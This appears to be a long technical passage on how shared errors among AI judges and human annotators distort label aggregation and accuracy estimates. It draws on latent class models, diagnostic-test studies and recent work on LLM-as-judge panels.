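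The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their mistakes had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 94.0% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates.

Differences in difficulty explain only a small part of this. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which preserves that kind of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. A shared weakness at recognizing one particular answer doesn't explain it either. Among items with the same correct answer, the effective number was still between 1.85 and 2.40, so the judges clearly violated conditional independence.

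Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on 1,000 pairwise preferences from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better response is already established. On the preferences, the average correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges provided 1.99 effective votes. The table compares ways of combining the nine judges' votes:

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
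| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene's best result was a gain of 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, about a tenth of the distance to the independent panel. On MNLI it did worse than the majority vote. Weighting by accuracy helped even less, although Kohli used the answer key to set the weights. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Except on MNLI, the best single judge matched or beat all the methods in the table, though a developer would need checked labels to identify that judge.

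"Two votes" describes how much the panel's average varies, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. For example, when there are two possible answers, two equally accurate independent judges who break ties with a coin toss are no more accurate than one. But Kohli's panel beat its average member by 4.5 points on MNLI.

The measure also requires an answer key, because $r$ is a correlation between mistakes, so a developer with only votes cannot calculate it. Even with a key, some of the mistakes are debatable. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But the judges also shared errors on clearer items, and the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

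### Judges built in a different way

Developers might hope that a judge with a different design will make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each judgment applied one criterion from a rubric, such as grammar, to one piece of work, such as an essay.

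The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their mistakes were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, which is how often they gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. The models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident mistakes, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many.

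These were the most extreme cases. Across all of Jev's mistakes, the repetition rate was 19 to 34 points higher than expected on six of the sets and 9 points higher on the other. The Decider may also resemble the language models because some of its training data came from a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of the judges' shared mistakes may come from their instructions. The human raters used each benchmark's original guidelines, while the judges used rubrics that the researchers wrote. On a set of learners' essays, the human raters put 36% of ratings in the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models put at most 4% there. If the human raters followed a convention that the rubric left out, every judge using that rubric would be too strict in the same way. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings.

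*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that its two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both tended to reject valid alternatives to the expected answer. Each rejected 25–29% of these, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. A third judge with the same tendency would reject many of the same answers.

### Do people share fewer mistakes?

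Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of language questions, about twice as many as the AI judges. This implies an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the judges'. But Kohli treated the labelers as interchangeable, drawing ten of the hundred available labels for each item without tracking who gave them. The calculation therefore cannot show whether some people consistently make the same mistakes as each other.

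The answer key also favors the people because it counts their majority answer as correct. When most people make the same mistake, it is scored as the right answer, and the minority who avoided it are marked wrong. A hundred people therefore can't all be marked wrong on the same item, as all nine AI judges can, because the majority always matches the key.

People are likely to share mistakes. Annotators who follow the same guideline may misread it in the same way. If it asks for the "more complete" response and most of them take this to mean the longer one, hiring more annotators will repeat the error. The same happens if they tend to trust a confident tone. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes share AI judges' biases toward long answers and answers in a particular position.

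People's mistakes can also be stable. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose between two ways of completing short everyday scenarios. The people were right 71% of the time, but most of them were wrong on some scenarios. For example, most expected a wagon to move when someone sitting inside it pushed on it. The researchers also tested 70 other people and then repeated some of the questions they had missed. These people tended to make the same mistakes again and even defended them, which would be unlikely if they had been guessing.

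The language models made mistakes on many of the same scenarios as people, including the wagon. Across question types, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the performance of the model that resembled them most. Correlations between group averages, like this one, are usually much higher than correlations between one person's errors and one model's. The most accurate models resembled people less.

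### Do people and AI judges fail on the same items?

Several recent studies tested people and AI on the same items, though mostly on tasks with factual answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini with groups of three to five people on questions of knowledge, reading and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

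By subtraction, the model and the people were both wrong on 22.2% of items. If their errors were independent, this would have been 15.6%, so the correlation between their errors was about 0.29. Some of that correlation arises because the researchers pooled eight datasets that differ widely in difficulty. On one, the model scored 19% and the people 13%, while on another both scored above 80%. Using each dataset's own accuracies raises the share of joint errors expected under independence to about 19%, which leaves a correlation of roughly 0.16 within datasets.

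In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of legal evidence from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. All four models recognized every real photograph but missed most of the fakes from the best image generators. Part of the similarity in their errors therefore comes from a shared tendency to answer "real", which a statistical model with separate parameters for sensitivity and specificity could account for.

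People can be especially useful where an AI judge is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the items that the researchers passed to people because the AI had low confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%.

On this evidence, a person's vote usually adds more independent information than another AI judge's, but people and AI judges are not fully independent. Both also tend to disagree among themselves on the same material. *CulturalRiddles* reports that two human annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided its AI judges, and on only about 3% of the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed more on texts that had divided language models. These patterns suggest that the same items are difficult for people and AI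 judges, which is one cause of shared errors.

### When annotators ask a language model

A human label adds no independent information if the annotator copied it from a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The true number of affected projects could be higher, since researchers with more than five years' experience noticed AI use more often. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

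The survey also cites two estimates of how many workers do this. One put the share of crowd workers who used AI to produce text at 30–40% in 2023. In the other, from 2025, 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they used it for open-ended questions. All these figures concern writing. Annotators have less to gain from a chatbot when they only have to click on one of two responses, but their use of one would also be harder to detect. The most common clues in the survey were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, and only speed would be visible in preference labels because they contain no text.

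Suppose every annotator copies the same AI judge's answers on a random third of the comparisons, and otherwise makes independent mistakes at the same rate as the judge. The correlation between an annotator's errors and the judge's would be 0.33, about the same as the average between Kohli's AI judges on AlphaNLI. The correlation between two annotators' errors would be only 0.11, because both would copy the judge on just one comparison in nine.

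Annotators who do the work themselves can also adopt an AI's judgments when they see its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Without help, a majority of annotators applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, this rose to 81–87%. The share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%. If a researcher used the labels made with AI suggestions as the answer key, GPT-4's F1 score (where 1 is a perfect match) would rise from 0.47 to 0.79.

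The annotators spent at least as much time on the task as the unassisted group and failed about as many attention checks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the influence, and a developer relying on those checks would have missed it. Skywork's human labelers, described in the first section, could also consult AI assistants, but they had to look for help instead of receiving a ready-made answer, so the assistants may have influenced them less.

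*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied copying in preference labels, using 10,461 comparisons that were each labeled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to the human labels than the two experts' labels were to each other. Any method that rewards agreement could therefore rate an annotator who copied GPT-4 as more reliable than an expert.

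The researchers then replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Dawid–Skene ranked a genuine annotator above a cheater 68% of the time on average, and it did worse as the share of copiers grew. The researchers' method did so 85% of the time. It collects fresh GPT-4 labels and groups the comparisons by GPT-4's answer. Within each group, it scores annotators by how much more often they agree with another annotator on the same comparison than on different ones. Genuine annotators still show this extra agreement because they notice things that GPT-4 misses, while copiers lose most of their advantage. The method works best when the developer samples the same model that the cheaters used. With a different model, the copied labels often remained related to the human ones even within the groups.

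## What do shared errors do to the estimates, and can the votes reveal them?

Shared errors make the labelers who share them look more accurate than they are, and can make an accurate, independent labeler look like the worst on the panel. With three labelers and two possible answers, the votes cannot reveal shared errors, because the wrong estimates fit the votes perfectly. With four or more labelers, the votes often show that conditional independence is false, but they rarely show which labelers share errors.

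### Two AI judges and a better human labeler

Suppose two AI judges are each right on 70% of comparisons and agree on 90%, like the inaccurate pair in the first section. They are then both right on 65% of comparisons and both wrong on 25%. A person judges the same comparisons and is right on 80%, with errors unrelated to the judges' errors. The responses appear in random order, and each labeler's accuracy is the same whichever response is better.

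The person agrees with each judge on 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The average product of two votes is therefore 0.80 for the two judges, and 0.24 for the person and either judge. The three-labeler formula then gives

$$(2a_{\text{AI}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.80\times 0.24}{0.24} = 0.80, \qquad (2a_{\text{person}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.24\times 0.24}{0.80} = 0.072.$$

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
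|---|---|---|
| Each AI judge | 70% | 94.7% |
| Person | 80% | 63.4% |

The person is the best labeler but now ranks last. The formula attributes the judges' high agreement to accuracy, so the person appears to be wrong in most of the frequent cases where they disagree with both judges. These incorrect estimates exactly reproduce the frequencies of all eight vote patterns, so more comparisons would only make a developer more confident in them.

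Shared errors also make the combined verdicts less accurate. The log-odds rule gives each judge's vote a weight of 2.89 and the person's a weight of 0.55, so the person decides only when the judges split. The verdict is right on the 65% of comparisons where both judges are right and on 80% of the 10% where they split, for a total of 73%. This is worse than using the person's votes alone, yet the fitted model estimates that the verdicts are 96% accurate.

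### Two explanations for the same votes

Now add a second person, who is also right 80% of the time and also makes independent errors. The two people agree on 68% of comparisons. At least two explanations fit the votes of all four labelers:

| | The AI judges share errors | The people share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each AI judge | 70% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of each person | 80% | 63.4% |
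| Both AI judges wrong | 25% | 0.3% |
| Both people wrong | 4% | 20.6% |

The people's errors are independent of each other in the left-hand column, and the judges' errors are independent of each other in the right-hand column. In both columns, the judges' errors are unrelated to the people's errors.

Four votes can form 16 patterns. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the averages of 15 products (four single votes, six pairs, four triples and the product of all four) determine how often each pattern occurs. The single votes and triples average zero under both explanations, because showing the responses in the opposite order reverses their sign. The other seven averages also match, so both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern. However, a labeler's reliability (twice the accuracy minus one) is 0.4 for a judge and 0.6 for a person if the judges share errors, and 0.894 for a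 judge and 0.268 for a person if the people do.

| Product of votes | The AI judges share errors | The people share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge × judge | 0.80 | 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80 |
| Judge × person (four pairs) | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.894 × 0.268 = 0.24 |
| Person × person | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| All four | 0.80 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288 | 0.894 × 0.894 × 0.36 = 0.288 |

The choice between the two explanations matters most on the 18.6% of comparisons where both judges prefer one response and both people prefer the other. The people are right on 86% of these if the judges share errors, while the judges are right on 99% if the people share errors. Intermediate explanations also fit. For example, the judges could be 80% accurate and the people 70%, with some shared errors in each pair.

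Adding more labelers of the same two kinds would not show which column is correct. Suppose the AI judges share an opinion about each comparison, that opinion is right 72.4% of the time, and each judge departs from it at random on 5.3% of comparisons. This reproduces the left-hand column. If we instead call the judges' shared opinion "the truth" and call the original truth "the people's shared opinion", we get the right-hand column. Only the names have changed, so the votes of a hundred AI judges and a hundred people would fit both descriptions equally well.

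The four labelers' votes show that conditional independence fails for the panel as a whole. If all four made independent errors, multiplying the judge–judge average by the person–person average would give the same result as multiplying two judge–person averages. The first product is 0.288, but the second is 0.058. A developer still needs outside knowledge to decide which labelers share errors.

### Hearing tests with a known answer

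Pepe and Janes showed how large the distortion can be in real data by fitting the latent class model to three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known from a reference standard. The table compares the error rates. A false positive is a person with normal hearing whom the test classified as impaired, and a miss is a person with impaired hearing whom the test classified as normal.

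| | False positives, true rate | False positives, model's estimate | Misses, true rate | Misses, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |

The model understated all six error rates, four of them by more than half. It also estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when the true figure was 42%.

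In the formulas for three labelers, hearing impairment accounts for all the covariance between two tests, but the true error rates imply that it accounts for only 13–15%. The rest comes from something else the tests have in common. Pepe and Janes mention severity as a common cause of such dependence, because a severe case is likely to be positive on every test.

Unanimous results were especially misleading. For the 207 people with three positive tests, the model estimated a 99% chance of impairment, but only 63% were impaired. For the 162 people with three negative tests, it estimated a chance of less than 1%, but 23% were impaired. Choosing the more likely condition for each person is equivalent to a majority vote here. According to the model's probabilities, these diagnoses should have been right for 92% of people, but they were right for 63%. Calling everyone unimpaired would have been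 right for 58%.

Pepe and Janes had a reference standard, so they could test conditional independence directly, and they decisively rejected it. Without the reference standard, the data would have given them no reason to doubt the assumption, because three tests leave no degrees of freedom for checking it.

Pepe and Janes concluded that the estimates have no merit when independence fails. However, in simulations reported by Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but they were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth.

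The hearing data are an exception to that finding. If we treat test 1 as the truth, test 2 appears to have a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 76%. The latent class model gives 76% and 87%, and the true values are 62.5% and 64%. Treating test 1 as the truth also gives estimates closer to the true values for test 3, although it rates test 1 as perfect. Errors in the reference test usually make the other tests look worse, and shared errors make them look better, so the two biases partly cancelled here.

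### When the latent class is not the true class

When researchers can check latent class estimates, they often find them too optimistic. Uebersax explained why in 1988, and Spencer restated and extended the result in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008). The model finds whichever two categories best account for the votes, and these may not be the categories the researcher has in mind.

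Let $f$ and $s$ be a labeler's false-positive rate and sensitivity measured against the latent class. Let $w$ be the share of truly "no" items that the latent class also marks "no". The true false-positive rate is then

$$f_{\text{true}} = w f + (1-w)\,s.$$

This is a weighted average of $f$ and $s$, so it can't be lower than $f$ unless $s$ is lower than $f$. By the same argument, the true miss rate can't be lower than the estimated one. In the example with two AI judges and one person, the latent class is the judges' shared opinion, which matches the truth on 72.4% of comparisons. Each judge has an $f$ of 5.3% and an $s$ of 94.7%, so the formula gives 0.724 × 0.053 + 0.276 × 0.947 = 0.30, which is the judges' true error rate.

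The result requires two conditions. First, the labeler must vote "yes" at least as often when the latent class is "yes" as when it is "no", which a developer can check from the fitted model. Second, once the latent class is fixed, the vote must not depend on the true answer. The AI judges meet the second condition because only their shared opinion affects their votes. The person doesn't, because the person can be right when the judges' shared opinion is wrong. The guarantee of optimism therefore doesn't cover the person. The model underestimates the person's accuracy, and the labelers most at risk of being underrated this way are those who notice what the rest of the panel misses.

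Spencer also describes a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates whose official records showed whether they had ever received a D or an F. The survey asked about this in three ways:

| Question | Misses, according to the records | Misses, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

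The false-positive rates were all around 3% or less, and the model estimated them well. The misses suggest that the latent class was closer to "admits to a bad grade" than to "received a bad grade". A graduate who had forgotten an F, or preferred not to mention it, would probably deny it on both the first and third questions, and the model would count both denials as correct.

Even when the conditions hold, the result doesn't apply to the total number of each kind of mistake, because the model may also get prevalence wrong. Spencer shows that the model must underestimate at least one of the two totals, but we can't tell which. A developer therefore couldn't use the model to find out whether a panel more often wrongly favors long responses or short ones.

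The guarantee also weakens when the strength of each case affects the votes, as difficulty does in preference labeling. Spencer extends the result to such models and bounds how far they can overstate an error rate. Spencer's earlier study of 271 criminal trials used ratings of the evidence to model the juries' verdicts and the verdicts the judges would have given. The estimated chance of convicting a defendant in the "not guilty" class was 25% for juries and 37% for judges. The true rate for juries could be only slightly lower than the estimate, but the rate for judges could be up to 18 points lower, even before allowing for sampling error. The "true" class is also ambiguous here, because a defendant who committed the crime may still deserve an acquittal if the prosecution has not proved it.

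### Why the misfit appears in the wrong place

A developer with four or more labelers can fit the conditional independence model and look for pairs whose agreement it fails to reproduce. Researchers commonly treat such a pair as the one with shared errors. On the panel of two AI judges and two people, this leads to the wrong conclusion. Started from the majority vote, the Dawid–Skene algorithm settles on accuracies of 94.7% for the judges and 63.9% for the people:

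| Pair | Observed agreement | Agreement in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 90% | 89.9% |
| Judge and person | 62% | 62.4% |
| Two people | 68% | 53.9% |

The model reproduces the judges' agreement almost perfectly by estimating that they are highly accurate. Its estimates for the people are then too low to explain how often they agree with each other. If the developer adds a term for shared errors between the two people, the model will fit perfectly, with estimated accuracies of 94.7% for the judges and 63.4% for the people, even though it was the judges who shared errors.

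Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* that this usually happens. They simulated four medical tests. Tests 1 and 2 had correlated results among people with the disease, and all other pairs were conditionally independent. They varied the number of patients (500, 2,000 or 5,000), the prevalence (20% or 50%), the correlation (0.5 or 0.9), and the tests' sensitivities and specificities (60% or 90%). This gave 504 settings, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each.

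They fitted the conditional independence model to every dataset and left out the 6% where the fit did not converge. Their main diagnostic was the residual correlation, which is the observed correlation between two tests minus the correlation in the fitted model. They flagged a pair of tests if the 95% interval for its residual correlation excluded zero.

| Datasets | Tests 1 and 2 flagged (correct) | Tests 3 and 4 flagged (wrong) | At least one pair flagged |
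|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| 500 patients | 7.2% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| 5,000 patients | 17.3% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15.3% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 9.2% | 74.3% | 81.0% |

The wrong pair was flagged more than five times as often as the right one. Both were flagged more often when there were more patients. A stronger correlation between tests 1 and 2 made that pair less likely to be flagged, because the fitted model shifted further to match their agreement. Two chi-squared tests, which compare observed and fitted counts for each pair, flagged the right pair 10% of the time and the wrong pair about 50%. Chi-squared tests on all the vote patterns at once detected some misfit in about two-thirds of the datasets.

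The estimates were often badly wrong. The model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in some datasets. It also tended to underestimate prevalence and the specificities of tests 3 and 4, even though these two tests had no shared errors. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

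Okkaoglu and colleagues traced the pattern to the model's tendency to fit the pair of tests with the highest agreement at the expense of the other pairs. In one setting, every test had 90% sensitivity and specificity, so every pair would have agreed 82% of the time without the correlation. The correlation raised the agreement of tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for this pair but only 79% for tests 3 and 4, which actually agreed 82% of the time.

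The diagnostic worked as intended in a few settings where the two independent tests were much better than the correlated ones. When tests 3 and 4 had sensitivities and specificities of 90% and the two correlated tests had 60%, tests 3 and 4 agreed most often and therefore defined the latent class. The residual correlations flagged the correlated pair every time and no other pair. However, the accuracy estimates in that setting were already unbiased, so the developer had little need for the diagnostic.

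Okkaoglu and colleagues studied dependence only between one pair of tests and within one of the two classes. They also gave the correlated tests equal sensitivities, and some of their combinations are unlikely in medicine. AI judges share errors across whole panels, whichever answer is correct, so the 12% and 65% figures may not apply to them. The mechanism still should, because AI judges often agree with one another more than with people.

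### Poor fit without bias, and bias without poor fit

A model can fit badly and still give correct estimates. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data modeled on four HIV tests, two of which had correlated errors. With 2,000 patients, the independence model fitted badly, and its misfit score averaged between 54 and 79, compared with about 15 for a good fit. Its accuracy estimates were still unbiased. The other two tests detected more than 99% of infections and rarely gave false alarms, so they were enough to identify who was infected.

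Bias is more dangerous when routine checks of fit miss it. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, used rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, in Tanzania to examine what happens if patients fall into more than two states but the model allows only two. For example, people with antibodies from an old infection might be neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. The extra states were too slight for routine checks to detect, but they substantially biased the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

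Preference data could easily have extra states of this kind. In some comparisons, the longer response may be worse but contain a persuasive error. Labelers would vote on these much as they do when the longer response is better. A model with only two classes, "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better", would probably put most of them in the wrong one.

Small samples make detection harder still. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues tested overall checks of fit on simulated data resembling three published datasets (*Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*). They found that the checks can easily miss violations of independence when there are few patients. Readers often can't judge published studies for themselves, because many lack information on how well the model fitted and adequate evidence from outside the model, according to a 2014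 systematic review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*.

### Rival models of shared errors

A developer who has rejected the assumption of independent errors can choose from many models that allow shared errors. Erosheva and Joutard name two that underlie much of the medical work. A Gaussian random effects model gives each patient an unobserved trait, drawn from a bell curve, which shifts the error rates of all the tests. A finite mixture model divides patients into a few groups with different error rates.

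*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not be enough to tell which form is right. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, it is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". Pepe and Janes note that Albert and Dodd's accuracy estimates varied widely when they fitted different models to the same data.

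Differences in difficulty provide a simple example. Suppose four labelers are equally accurate and make independent errors on any given comparison, but some comparisons are harder than others. All four agree on 47% of comparisons, they split three to one on 34%, and they split evenly on 19%. Each of these explanations fits the votes exactly, apart from rounding:

| Easier comparisons | Harder comparisons | Overall accuracy |
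|---|---|---|
| 50.0%, with 95% accuracy | 50.0%, with 55% accuracy | 75.0% |
| 31.5%, with 100% accuracy | 68.5%, with 68.6% accuracy | 78.5% |
| 51.2%, with 94.7% accuracy | 48.8%, with 50% accuracy | 72.9% |

The votes rule out a single level of difficulty, which would make unanimous verdicts rarer than they are. But they don't determine how difficulty varies, or therefore how accurate the labelers are. Adding a fifth equally accurate labeler would provide no more information, but adding a sixth would, because the average product of all six votes would be 0.266, 0.317 and 0.263 in the three rows. Telling the top and bottom rows apart would still take a very large number of comparisons because their values are so close.

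The range of 73% to 79% is fairly narrow because none of these explanations includes comparisons that mislead the labelers. If each labeler in the top row were right only 5% of the time on one in five of the "easy" comparisons, overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 66%, but the pattern of votes would stay the same. When the responses appear in random order, a comparison that 95% of labelers get right produces the same pattern of votes as one that 95% get wrong, however many labelers there are.

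Using the wrong model of shared errors can be worse than assuming errors are independent. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that a popular model with one shared trait sometimes did worse than the independence model when the true pattern of correlations was more varied.

### What disagreement proves

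Votes can prove that some labelers are less accurate than the developer needs, even without any assumption about how their errors are related. As the first section showed, each disagreement between two labelers lowers the highest average accuracy they could have.

The same reasoning applies to a whole panel. In the example with two AI judges and two people, all four labelers agree on 42.6% of comparisons, split three to one on 35.6% and split evenly on 21.8%. If the larger side were right every time, the panel's average accuracy would be

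$$0.426 + 0.356\times 0.75 + 0.218\times 0.5 = 80.2\%.$$

The labelers' true average accuracy is 75%. A developer who required every labeler to be right at least 85% of the time would know that this panel fails that requirement, whatever errors its members share.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this logic into a general procedure. The developer sets a requirement, such as being right more than half the time on each kind of answer. A program then goes through every possible combination of A wins, B wins and ties in the unknown answer key and checks whether all the labelers could meet the requirement. If no combination would let them all meet it, at least one labeler must fall short, and the program raises an alarm. As long as a correct answer key exists, there are no false alarms.

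The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark of chatbot conversations. The two graders are GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators:

| | Creators: A is better | Creators: B is better | Creators: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: A is better | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4: B is better | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

These votes don't set off the alarm for the requirement of more than 50% on each kind of answer, although Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they do. Both graders would meet the requirement under one possible answer key, in which A is better in the five comparisons where GPT-4 chose A, the four in the bottom row's first and last cells are ties, and B is better in the other 16. GPT-4 would then be right on all 5 A wins, 10 of the 16 B wins and all 4 ties. The creators would be right on 3 of the 5 A wins, all 16 B wins and 3 of the 4 ties.

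The alarm goes off if the developer requires each grader to have more than two-thirds accuracy on each label. The creators chose A four times, so they can meet that standard only if there are at most five A wins. They chose "tie" three times, which allows at most four ties. GPT-4 chose B ten times, which allows at most 14 B wins. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must fall short.

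Human experts had also judged these comparisons, and Corrada-Emmanuel used their majority opinion as the answer key. By that key, GPT-4 was right on only one of four A wins, and the creators were right on only one of seven ties. Both graders therefore failed the 50% requirement, but this could not be proved from the votes alone.

An alarm also can't identify the labeler at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the developer can enter a proposed answer key as one more grader, but if that sets off the alarm, the error could be in the key. The method can't detect a mistake that all the labelers share, either. With no other labelers, the two AI judges from the start of this section would pass any requirement for overall accuracy up to 95%, although each is right only 70% of the time.

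## Do models that allow for shared errors do better?

Models that allow for shared errors often beat the majority vote, in some tests by around ten percentage points. But they need outside information or extra assumptions to determine which agreement between labelers reflects the truth. Two recent studies report large gains on panels of AI judges but omit an important comparison with the accuracy of the best single judge.

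### A term for each pair of labelers

The most direct remedy is to give each pair of labelers its own term for shared errors. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, do this for veterinary tests. Among animals with the same true condition, the term is the share that both tests classify correctly, minus the share expected if their errors were independent:

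$$\eta_{jk} = P(\text{both right}) - a_j a_k.$$

Here $a_j$ is test $j$'s accuracy for that condition. Sick and healthy animals have separate terms. Dividing $\eta_{jk}$ by $\sqrt{a_j(1-a_j)\,a_k(1-a_k)}$ gives a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Schoneberg and colleagues used studies in which the true condition was known to calculate correlations of 0.33 and 0.49 for two toxoplasmosis tests in pigs, and 0.17 and 0.18 for two tests for a parasitic worm in people.

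The two AI judges in the previous section are each right on 70% of comparisons and both right on 65%. The covariance of their errors, $\eta$, is therefore 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16, which is a correlation of 0.76. A developer who knew this covariance could correct the three-labeler formula. When accuracy doesn't depend on which response is better, shared errors raise the average product of two votes by $4\eta$, or 0.64 here. Subtracting this from the judges' average product of 0.80 leaves 0.16, and the formula then gives the true accuracies of 70% for each judge and 80% for the person.

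The votes do not supply that figure. Each row below reproduces the votes of the two judges and the person exactly:

| Assumed covariance of the AI judges | Accuracy of each AI judge | Accuracy of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 63.4% |
| 0.10 | 81.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.16 (true value) | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.18 | 64.1% | 92.4% |

For three tests, Schoneberg and colleagues have 15 unknowns, including a term for all three tests together in each condition, but only 7 data points. Their algorithm avoids estimating everything at once. It holds the covariances fixed while it estimates the accuracies, then holds the accuracies fixed while it updates the covariances, and repeats. They tested it on 10,000 simulated animals in each of five scenarios, alongside a Bayesian version of the same model. The table shows the largest error in any estimate, in percentage points, when the search started from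 values at or fairly near the truth:

| Simulated tests | Independence model | Iterative method | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Two strongly dependent, 40% prevalence | 20.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Two strongly dependent, 3% prevalence | 77.0 | 86.4 | 15.0 |
| Three moderately dependent | 15.7 | 5.9 | 18.7 |
| Based on brucellosis tests in cattle | 19.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

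The covariance terms helped in most of the scenarios with dependent tests. But both methods usually gave wrong answers when they started from poor guesses. Within each scenario, the iterative method's correct and incorrect solutions had the same likelihood, so comparing likelihoods could not identify the correct one. Much of the improvement therefore came from the prior knowledge in the starting values.

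### One shared trait instead of many pairs

A panel of nine labelers has 36 pairs, which makes pairwise terms expensive. The random-effects model that Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed for medical tests in 1996 is more economical, because a single unobserved trait, $z$, affects every test at once. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study a version for AI judges:

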